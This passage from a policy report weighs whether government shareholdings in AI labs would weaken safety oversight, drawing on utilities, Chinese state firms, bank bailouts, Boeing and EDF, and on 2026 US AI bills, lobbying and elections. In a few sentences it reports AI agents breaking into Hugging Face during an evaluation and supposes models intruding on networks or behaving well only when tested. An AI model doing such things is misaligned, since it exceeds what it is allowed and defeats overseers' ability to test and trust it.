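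This protection is the best argument that ownership could make AI safer. Directors normally have to consider what a decision costs the shareholders. A regulator depends largely on what the company discloses, whereas a director can ask about a model months before its release. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder resolution but would need the support of some private shareholders to pass one.

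Two other provisions could undermine that power. The first would let Congress distribute 5 per cent of the fund's value to the public each year. Sanders estimates that the first payments would be about $1,000 per person. SAN puts the fund at $7 trillion, so the payments would total about $350 billion a year. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of the shares and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders admits that many of them are not yet profitable. Once voters came to expect $1,000 a year, they too would have a reason to oppose a costly safety rule.

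The second provision would forbid the commission to vote its shares in ways that coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. This is clearly meant to prevent a government cartel, but it might well also rule out a joint pause in training or an agreement among labs to delay their releases. The commission would then own half of every major lab but be unable to arrange the kind of restriction that sets each lab back least.

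Congress is a long way from passing the bill, which had not received a committee hearing by July. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

### Critics who fear favouritism

Most published criticism of these plans concerns competition and political freedom. DeHaven objects that the government would be a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". Sacks, the former White House adviser, warned that nationalising AI would speed up the merging of companies and government and could lead to a Chinese-style system of social control. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, notes that these would be the first direct federal stakes in an industry's dominant firms, and expects the government to protect firms it holds shares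 in from new competitors.

If the institute is right, an equity stake could weaken or strengthen safety rules. A government that owned part of OpenAI might test the company's models leniently. It might also support strict licensing for everyone else, because expensive rules would protect its investment from smaller competitors. Such rules could reduce some risks even if officials adopted them for bad reasons.

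The conflict could also appear in routine decisions. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the institute's president, has asked who gets the contract if the Pentagon owns shares in one supplier and a competitor offers a better price. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* repeats his question in arguing against a proposal to let the Pentagon buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries. The same conflict would arise if several labs' models were waiting for a government safety test and the government owned part of only one lab.

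### Separating the shareholder from the regulator

The OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises recommend that governments separate their role as owner from their role as regulator, so that officials who write and enforce the rules are not responsible for the return on the shares. The United States would violate this principle if it bought a stake in OpenAI the way it bought one in Intel, through the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary would then be responsible for testing the company's models through CAISI, promoting them abroad and protecting the value of the government's shares.

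Putting the shares in another department would help only a little, because both departments would still answer to the president. Hillman suggests a fund run by people "somewhat insulated from politics", but concedes that this may be too much to ask. Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, publishes audited annual reports, but it has had since the 1970s to develop its rules. The US government's portfolio has no chief investment officer, and the Cato Institute found that 22 of the government's 41 corporate stakes had only been announced.

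Non-voting shares would keep officials out of the company's decisions, but the public would still gain from a higher share price. Diversification would make the fund less dependent on that price. If OpenAI made up 5 per cent of the fund's assets, a 10 per cent fall in its value would reduce the fund by half a per cent. OpenAI's April proposal described a diversified fund, whereas its July offer would start the fund with AI shares alone. To diversify, the fund would have to sell some of those shares, which Sanders's bill forbids.

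The government could also give the shares away. Axios mentions the possibility of putting them into Trump accounts, investment accounts for Americans under 18. Dividing $42.6 billion among about 73 million children would give each roughly $580, and a restriction that reduced OpenAI's value by 10 per cent would cost each child $58. No official would then manage a public holding in a company the government regulates, although parents might still follow the share price.

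Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax on the whole industry would give the government no reason to favor one lab or protect its share price. But a tax on profits would raise little from OpenAI while the company is losing money, whereas donated shares would immediately give the public a claim on its future profits.

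## Evidence from other industries that states owned or protected

Governments have owned or protected power plants, oil companies, banks and aircraft makers for decades, and researchers have studied how those companies behaved. These industries allow comparisons that are not possible with only a handful of frontier AI labs. Most of the evidence suggests that close ties to the state weaken safety rules, though in some cases only slightly, and a few state-owned companies have accepted very expensive safety rules.

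### Public ownership and ordinary violations

American environmental law allows an unusually fair comparison of public and private facilities, because it applies the same rules to both when they do the same work. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, about 13 per cent of which were publicly owned. They also studied 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013, of which 89 per cent were public. They controlled for each facility's size or type, its earlier violations, its state and the income of the surrounding county.

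They expected public facilities to break the rules more often because compliance is harder for them to fund and being caught harms them less. A private company can often pass the cost of a filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public plant has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. A public plant that is caught has no investors to lose and rarely faces closure. Regulators punish a violation when they would lose more by tolerating it than by penalising it, and they have more to lose by penalising public bodies, which are more likely to win an appeal.

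The results fit this account, but most of the differences are modest. In a research summary in *Environmental Regulation*, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) report that public power plants and hospitals were 9 per cent more likely than similar private ones to break clean-air rules and 20 per cent more likely to commit a high-priority violation. Only about 5 per cent of facilities had high-priority status in a given year, so the 20 per cent difference means roughly one extra serious violator per hundred facilities. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations, or about one extra violation per utility every fifty years. They were also 29 per cent more likely to violate monitoring rules, such as by failing to take samples on time. The monitoring gap is better evidence of how utilities are managed, because they can always take samples but can't always control the quality of their source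 water.

Regulators were 20 per cent less likely to fine a public violator of the clean-air rules than a private one, but only 1 per cent less likely to impose some kind of punitive sanction. They were 3 per cent less likely to take formal action against a public water utility. Officials evidently did act against public facilities, but preferred penalties that didn't take money from taxpayers.

Most of these facilities belonged to towns and counties, so they are only loosely comparable to a national champion. The public bears the full cost of a fine on a city's water utility. If the US government owned 5 per cent of a lab and fined it $100 million, the treasury would collect the whole fine and its shares would lose about $5 million in value. The reason for leniency that Konisky and Teodoro describe would therefore be much weaker for a minority stake than for full ownership.

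The Institute for Policy & Social Research's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* describes a newer study in which the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson examined 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities that discharged wastewater in six US states between 1997 and 2016. Government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after regulators penalised them. The economists found no significant effect on private facilities, though this may only be because the penalties were too small for private owners to notice.

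Earnhart and Jacobson found that municipal treatment plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities, but regulators also penalised them more often. Other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, broke the limits less often than private ones. Public ownership therefore doesn't reliably lead to more violations or more lenient enforcement. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that public managers respond to pressures other than money. If so, a public reprimand might influence a state-owned company more than a fine would.

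### Companies that outrank their regulators

In the American studies, the regulator had clear authority over the facilities. China's largest state companies often have more political power than the officials who are supposed to control them. In *Central Protectionism in China*, Eaton and Kostka (2017) collected 2,370 reported environmental violations by companies owned by the central government between 2004 and 2016. Four electricity generators and two oil companies accounted for 62 per cent of the violations. Eaton and Kostka also drew on more than 190 interviews with officials, managers and campaigners.

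The companies answer to SASAC, the commission that manages the central government's holdings. SASAC is responsible for "maintaining and increasing the value of state assets", and it helps to decide which managers the Communist Party promotes. For years it judged managers mainly on profit and return on equity. The environment ministry had no part in these evaluations, so it had little influence over managers' careers. The rank of many company heads further weakened the ministry's position. In 2010, 54 of the roughly 120 companies had a head with the rank of a government minister, while the environment agency had become a full ministry only in 2008.

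Officials in one district of Shanxi province wanted two state-owned power companies to use less energy. They appealed to the city, the province and finally the parent company's headquarters in Beijing, without success. They also feared the companies would cut off the district's electricity if pushed too hard. A government that relies on a lab's models for intelligence or defence could be in a similar position, although the United States has several labs to choose from, while the district had only one supply of power.

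The database cannot show that state companies pollute more than private ones, because it contains no private companies. Large generators run many coal plants and would have many violations under any owner. Eaton and Kostka acknowledge this, and cite a study that gives some support to the opposite view, that managers hoping for promotion have good reason to obey the state. Their figures may also understate the problem, since powerful companies can keep incidents out of the records. The interviews are better evidence than the count, because they explain how a company can ignore an order that officials have issued.

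Officials did sometimes win against state-owned oil companies. After an industrial accident in the city of Anqing in 2013, residents posted pictures of the pollution online, and the local environment bureau fined Sinopec 90,000 yuan, or roughly $15,000. The bureau's new head was a former vice-mayor with support in Beijing. In the same year, a court froze 22 bank accounts belonging to a PetroChina oil field that had refused to pay for years of leaks. The provincial government had already tried and failed to settle the dispute, but the freeze brought the company back to negotiations. In both cases, the company could not easily ignore the official or court that took up the matter.

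A later Chinese reform transferred authority over local environmental enforcement to higher levels of government, further from the local officials who protected companies. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources* finds that pollution fell, mainly because those officials could no longer shield polluters so easily and not because inspectors had more resources. This remedy works less well for a national champion because its protectors are in the central government, so moving enforcement upward brings it closer to them.

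### Aid that changes how much risk a company takes

Financial rescues show how state support affects a company's own decisions, separately from what regulators do. During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, the US Treasury put $205 billion into banks through its Capital Purchase Program. In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) collected data on banks' applications to the program and compared how approved and rejected applicants changed. They used records of nearly all American mortgage applications from 2006 to 2010, as well as data on large corporate loans and the banks' investments.

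Approved banks did not lend noticeably more than rejected ones, but they lent to riskier borrowers. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with rejected banks. They also bought more risky securities and fewer safe ones. Their ratio of capital to assets, which regulators watch closely, improved by 13.6 per cent relative to rejected banks, yet their default risk rose by 21.4 per cent. The ratio could improve while risk rose because the banks mostly moved towards riskier assets within the same regulatory category. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014), the journal version, reports the same pattern.

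Some banks won approval but never received the money, and they increased their risk by a similar amount. That suggests the government's endorsement mattered more than its cash, perhaps because a bank that had won approval once expected help again. If so, a company might start taking more risk once officials name it a national champion, even without a loan. The White House has denied that it would bail out an AI company, which should weaken the effect if lenders and managers believe it.

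The Treasury may have approved banks that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to account for this using banks' geographical connections to members of the congressional finance committees, which affected their chances of approval. The method works only if those connections did not affect risk in any other way, and they might have, since a well-connected bank could have expected a rescue long before it applied. They also compared approved and rejected banks in similar financial condition and got much the same results. Esade's *Risky business* describes a newer study of 1980 to 2014, by Del Viva and colleagues, that also finds that bailouts encourage risk-taking. They warn that shares in rescued banks can come to resemble lottery tickets.

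The capital ratios are a reason to be cautious about relying on a fixed set of safety tests. A lab could pass every test in its frontier safety framework, the policy listing the dangerous capabilities it checks for, while taking more risk in areas the tests don't cover. For example, it might keep a model's score on a chemical weapons test below the threshold but give the model much wider access to the lab's own computer systems.

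### A private champion with a share in its own regulation

Boeing had no state shareholder when it developed the 737 MAX, but it was a champion in the broader sense, as the United States' only maker of large airliners and a major defence contractor. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a software system called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

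The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, but Boeing did much of the checking itself. American law lets the FAA authorise employees on a manufacturer's payroll to represent the agency and report on whether the company's designs and finished aircraft meet the rules. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that congressional investigators complained that the FAA had delegated much of its oversight in this way and that its managers had undercut their own staff.

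Those investigators worked for 18 months, received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. Their final report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames the crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with regulations. The committee took that as further evidence that the regulatory system was flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice.

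The Democratic staff of the committee wrote the report, and "capture" is their interpretation of the lapses they document. A competing explanation is a shortage of experts. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a blog post that defends delegation, the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers. With so few engineers, the agency would have to rely on Boeing even if it had no wish to protect the company. The two explanations call for different remedies, because hiring more engineers helps an agency that lacks expertise but does little for one whose managers overrule the engineers they have.

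After the crashes, the FAA became much stricter. In November 2019 it stopped letting Boeing certify each finished 737 MAX as safe to fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. Officials tried to return the authority in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and that inspections of the 737 were turning up a growing number of problems. The plan stalled after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

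In its next, more careful attempt, the FAA had its own inspectors and Boeing's issue the certificates in alternate weeks from September 2025. FAA (2026) reported that eight months of data showed comparable production quality whichever side had issued them. On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the authority to issue certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) describes the decision as the end of a safety review, though the FAA says it will continue its own inspections and audits.

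Alternating the inspectors was a sensible test, because both sides examined the same production lines over the same period. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and had a strong incentive to be strict. The test also checked whether each finished aircraft matched its approved design. MCAS was a fault in the design itself, so eight months of good production data are very weak evidence of whether the FAA would now catch a similar mistake.

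Several European governments have long held shares in Airbus, but the certification scandal happened at Boeing, which had no state shareholder. R Street, a think tank, argues against public stakes in AI companies by describing how French and German leaders bargained over which country's workers would lose their jobs after production of the Airbus A380 fell two years behind schedule, at an initial cost of $7 billion. The case shows political interference, but it doesn't show that Airbus built less safe aircraft.

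### EDF's closed reactors

The strongest counterexample is EDF, a French electricity company that was more than four-fifths state-owned in 2021. Late that year, an inspection at the Civaux nuclear plant found corrosion cracks in pipes that would carry emergency cooling water to the reactor. EDF shut its four largest reactors and later closed others for checks and repairs. Europe was entering an energy crisis, so the reactors' electricity was far more valuable than usual and the government badly wanted it. EDF's nuclear output fell by more than a fifth in 2022, and the company lost nearly €18 billion.

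The cracks caused only part of the loss. The pandemic had delayed ordinary maintenance, which kept other reactors closed, and the government made EDF sell some of its electricity well below the market price. Even so, the closures for cracks cost the company many billions of euros, and the state, its main owner, accepted them.

French law helps to explain why. The nuclear safety authority has been independent of ministers since 2006 and can order EDF to close a reactor. EDF found the cracks and began the closures itself, but it knew the authority would have to approve its repairs. EDF also had a commercial reason for caution, because it ran every power reactor in France and had built them to a few standard designs, so a serious accident at one could have forced it to close many more.

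State ownership may even have made the closures easier. A private company facing such a loss might have gone bankrupt, and its managers might have delayed the inspections to avoid finding out how bad the cracks were. Nobody expected France to let EDF fail, and in 2023 the state took over the rest of the company. The expectation of state support encouraged American banks to take risks but allowed EDF to put safety first, so the effect of a state guarantee seems to depend on what other consequences a company fears.

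### Conditions that separate the cases

| Case | Position of the regulator | Visibility of the danger | Who bears the cost of an accident | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public plants and utilities | Separate, but fines cost taxpayers | Tests and monitoring reveal most violations | Mainly the public | Mixed: more violations in most comparisons, fewer in some |
| Chinese central state companies | Often weaker than the company | Visible locally, though officials can hide it | Mainly people living nearby | Many violations, with few and small penalties |
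| US banks approved for aid | Watched capital ratios | Hidden within asset categories | Partly the state | Riskier loans and investments |
| Boeing before the crashes | Relied on the company's employees | Hidden until an aircraft crashed | Passengers first, then Boeing | A dangerous design passed certification |
| EDF | Independent, with power to close reactors | Inspectors could find the cracks | The public, EDF and the state as owner | Long and costly closures |

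Ownership doesn't explain these cases well, since state-owned companies appear at both ends of the range and Boeing was private. The regulator's independence explains more. EDF faced an authority that ministers could not overrule, while China's environment ministry had to deal with managers of equal rank. Legal separation alone doesn't make a regulator independent, however. The FAA had no stake in Boeing but relied on Boeing's employees for much of what it knew. These five cases differ in too many other ways to prove that independence made the difference, though the Chinese reform suggests it did.

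American labs are closer to Boeing than to EDF on this condition. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes AI exports, and its tests are voluntary. The labs do most of the testing themselves because they have the models, the computing power and most of the experts. Boeing's certifiers had legal duties to the FAA, whereas a lab's safety staff answer only to the lab unless a law or contract provides otherwise.

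The danger also has to be visible early enough for somebody to act on it. The FAA took away Boeing's authority after two crashes that investigators could trace to a particular sensor and a particular program. Some AI accidents would be just as clear, for instance if a model broke into another company's network and left records of what it did. Others would be hard to trace. If a criminal used several models to plan an attack, no developer would be obviously responsible. If a model behaved well only when it detected a test, an inspector couldn't measure the flaw as they would a crack in metal. The banks may be a better comparison, because their risk grew while the official figures improved.

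Safety is profitable for a lab only up to a point. Business customers won't pay for a model that leaks their data or deletes their files, so labs have good commercial reasons to prevent those failures. They have much less reason to prevent a catastrophe whose damages would exceed their assets, since a bankrupt company pays only what it has. EDF ran all of France's reactors, so it could expect to bear most of the commercial damage from a nuclear accident there. An AI lab would share the damage from an accident it caused with its competitors, who might face the same new restrictions, but it loses customers to them immediately if it delays a release to prevent one.

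## How favoured companies shape the rules written for them in the United States

The US government holds no shares in any frontier lab, yet since 2025 it has repeatedly sided with AI companies against state legislatures that wanted to regulate them. This kind of political protection requires only that a government depend on an industry for something it values. Trump depends on AI for economic growth, rising share prices and the country's standing against China.

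Share prices give the quickest signal. In November 2026, Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, according to Lau and colleagues. That is nearly forty times the $26.7 billion in government shareholdings that CFR counted. Private investors bore the loss, but many of them vote, so a falling market can hurt a president far more than a loss on the government's own shares.

Timing also favours protecting companies from restrictions. The harm from restricting a company is immediate and the company will complain about it, while the accident the restriction might prevent is uncertain and could happen under a later president.

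### The order against state laws

Congress has passed no safety law for frontier AI, so the states have written the binding rules. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. House Republicans later considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea, according to Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*. Trump argued that state rules threatened AI investment and growth, and on 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order against them.

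Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) declares that to win, "United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order is unusually clear about the motive for removing rules, which is to help these companies succeed in a race with foreign adversaries.

A president cannot repeal a state law, but he can put legal and financial pressure on states to drop it. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and deny states that had them part of the money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

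Colorado was the first state to give way. Its 2024 AI Act targeted discrimination by automated systems, and both Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies on notifying the public. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but the state might have softened the law without them. The case is also weak evidence about frontier safety, because the law was not mainly about catastrophic risk.

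The White House followed in March 2026 with a legislative framework. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" or conflict with the strategy for "global AI dominance". The administration also opposed creating a federal body to regulate AI broadly. If Congress had adopted both positions, states would have lost authority over AI development without any federal regulator gaining comparable authority.

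### Audits in exchange for a freeze

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the main duties. Each company would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that it was following the plan. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them.

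The draft would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with similar federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office called this "federalizing" them. A lab would therefore have gained little relief from existing rules, and the main benefit would have been protection from stricter ones that a state might pass after an accident. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor for state rules into a ceiling.

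*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Opponents included the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause.

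The sponsors then broke up the package. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills with most of the package's contents cleared the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter requirements for larger companies. All of them would have to report serious safety incidents and publish information about new models. Companies that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and had revenue above $50 million would need a public safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with more than $10 billion in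 spending and $5 billion in revenue would need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety continuously. The executive order had justified preemption partly by the burden on start-ups, but nearly all start-ups would fall below these thresholds.

The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding. This would be the strongest federal safety power over AI yet, but it would also protect the labs, because no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds and the secretary would have to justify each order at a hearing if the company asked for one.

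The bill's standard for acceptable safety could also favour champions. A company's precautions would suffice if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If an assessor counted economic growth or a lead over China among the benefits, a champion's most powerful models could pass while still posing considerable risk.

Obernolte and Trahan both said the bill would protect the public without slowing innovation, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill. Critics of preemption had less reason to welcome it, since it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing or incident reporting.

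After the Democrats won Congress in November, Trahan changed that clause. Under her outline of 19 November, the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she also wants audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

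### Power to shut a system down

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied the order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

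Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. The bill would probably not have covered that incident, because it excludes both incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. OpenAI had not released the model involved.

A later proposal, the American AI Security Act, would make companies submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for 30 days, and sometimes 60, before releasing them. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. A company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the agency missed its deadline, the company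 could release the model anyway. The bill would replace the voluntary testing in Trump's June order with a legal duty.

### The White House Accord

Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results.

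The accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. They therefore choose their own auditors and decide much of how the audits work, and they face no legal penalty for ignoring the results. A serious audit could still uncover problems that a company's own staff had missed or hidden. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* notes that the text leaves room for later laws.

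All six companies made the same promises, so the accord is at least coordinated. It might have been harder to arrange without the president, because competitors who agree on limits risk breaking antitrust law. In the same quarter, OpenAI was lobbying for antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

In early December 2026, none of the bills had become law:

| Measure | Effect on state laws | Position |
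|---|---|---|
| Preemption order, December 2025 | Challenges them in court and withholds funds | In force; no court had ruled on its theory by late November |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Freezes rules on development for three years | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Original bars new duties in three areas; revision keeps stronger laws | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; revised text unpublished |
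| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu rejects federal standards that act as a ceiling | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | Signed and voluntary |

Lieu wanted a vote before the old Congress ended in January. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers still disagreed about preemption and which safety rules a final law should contain.

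### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. The companies use different legal definitions of lobbying, so these figures cannot be compared exactly. They add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at about $7.5 million and found that spending had risen 61 per cent in a year.

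Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter on lobbying, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), so the labs are still catching up with older technology companies. The sums are also small compared with what is at stake. If a successful launch is worth around $1 billion a month to OpenAI, the company spent about as much on lobbying in the whole quarter as it would lose by delaying a launch for an hour.

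The companies' lobbying goes beyond opposing rules. Anthropic's topics included export controls and a bill to make data-centre companies pay for their electricity. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the lobbying campaign was as much about deterring regulation as winning government support for the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). If she is right, labs ask for government backing and lighter rules in the same meetings.

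Far more money went into the November elections, and it came from both sides. The table takes the sums raised from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) and the spending from CNBC's count up to 20 October, as relayed by UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*:

| | For faster development and uniform national rules | For stronger safeguards and state powers |
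|---|---|---|
| Largest group | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
| Raised by that group | $125 million | $80 million |
| Main AI-industry donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, about half the total |
| Side's spending on primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Side's spending on the general election | About $8 million | $6.9 million |

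The spending figures add up to $73 million, but CNBC gives a total of about $78.5 million, so the breakdown is incomplete. Even so, supporters of stricter rules were not outspent on federal candidates. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the groups as independent of them. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million of their own money, while Anthropic gave as a company.

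The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who wrote significant AI safety rules in the state assembly. An Anthropic-backed group spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost by 39 per cent to 35. His defeat could still frighten other legislators, who may not expect a rival company to defend them.

Leading the Future also backed Obernolte in his June primary and called its candidates "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). He has a graduate degree in AI and had chaired the House AI task force, so the group probably chose him for views he already held.

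### What voters did

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, reports that most of Leading the Future's candidates in close races lost. In South Carolina, two industry-aligned committees spent $4.8 million backing a Republican Senate candidate who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But Republicans lost across the country, and the Republicans backed by Public First also did badly, so these defeats do not show that voters punished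 candidates for taking AI money.

The exit poll is similarly difficult to interpret, because a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of AI would give the same answer. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) points out that polls before the election did not show AI near the top of voters' concerns. The CNBC survey provides clearer evidence. In that survey, 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32 per cent did not.

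The election changed what politicians were willing to propose, whatever the voters' reasons. Trahan rewrote her preemption clause within three weeks. House progressives had introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies a few days before the vote. White House favour protects a company less when voters can replace legislators who agree with the president.

### Nvidia's chief executive returns

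Nvidia's dealings with the Trump administration show how a favoured company can influence the export rules that apply to it. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued publicly against the controls and met Trump in July. Days later, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. In August, Trump said Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

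Trump, Vance and several cabinet members then pressed the directors to change their minds. Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* (2026) reports that Trump feared for the stock market and worried that a Chinese company might hire Huang. The board voted unanimously on 22 November to reinstate Huang and announced it the next day. Boyle, Green and Trentmann's *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers* quotes Trump as saying, "I believe my intervention was very important." Nvidia's shares rose by more than a quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Trump pressured Nvidia to bring Jensen back* quotes Trump calling the company "a rocket ship" that was taking the whole market with it.

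The board might have reversed itself anyway, because many employees and prominent figures in Silicon Valley wanted Huang back. The government's role in the security question is more troubling. According to TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return*, Trump said that the directors had asked whether Huang's return was a security risk and that "we gave them assurances". IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors* reports that on 12 November the attorney general said the FBI was still investigating the woman's alleged links to the Chinese government. An administration that has publicly vouched for an executive will be embarrassed if its own investigators later conclude that the executive is a security risk.

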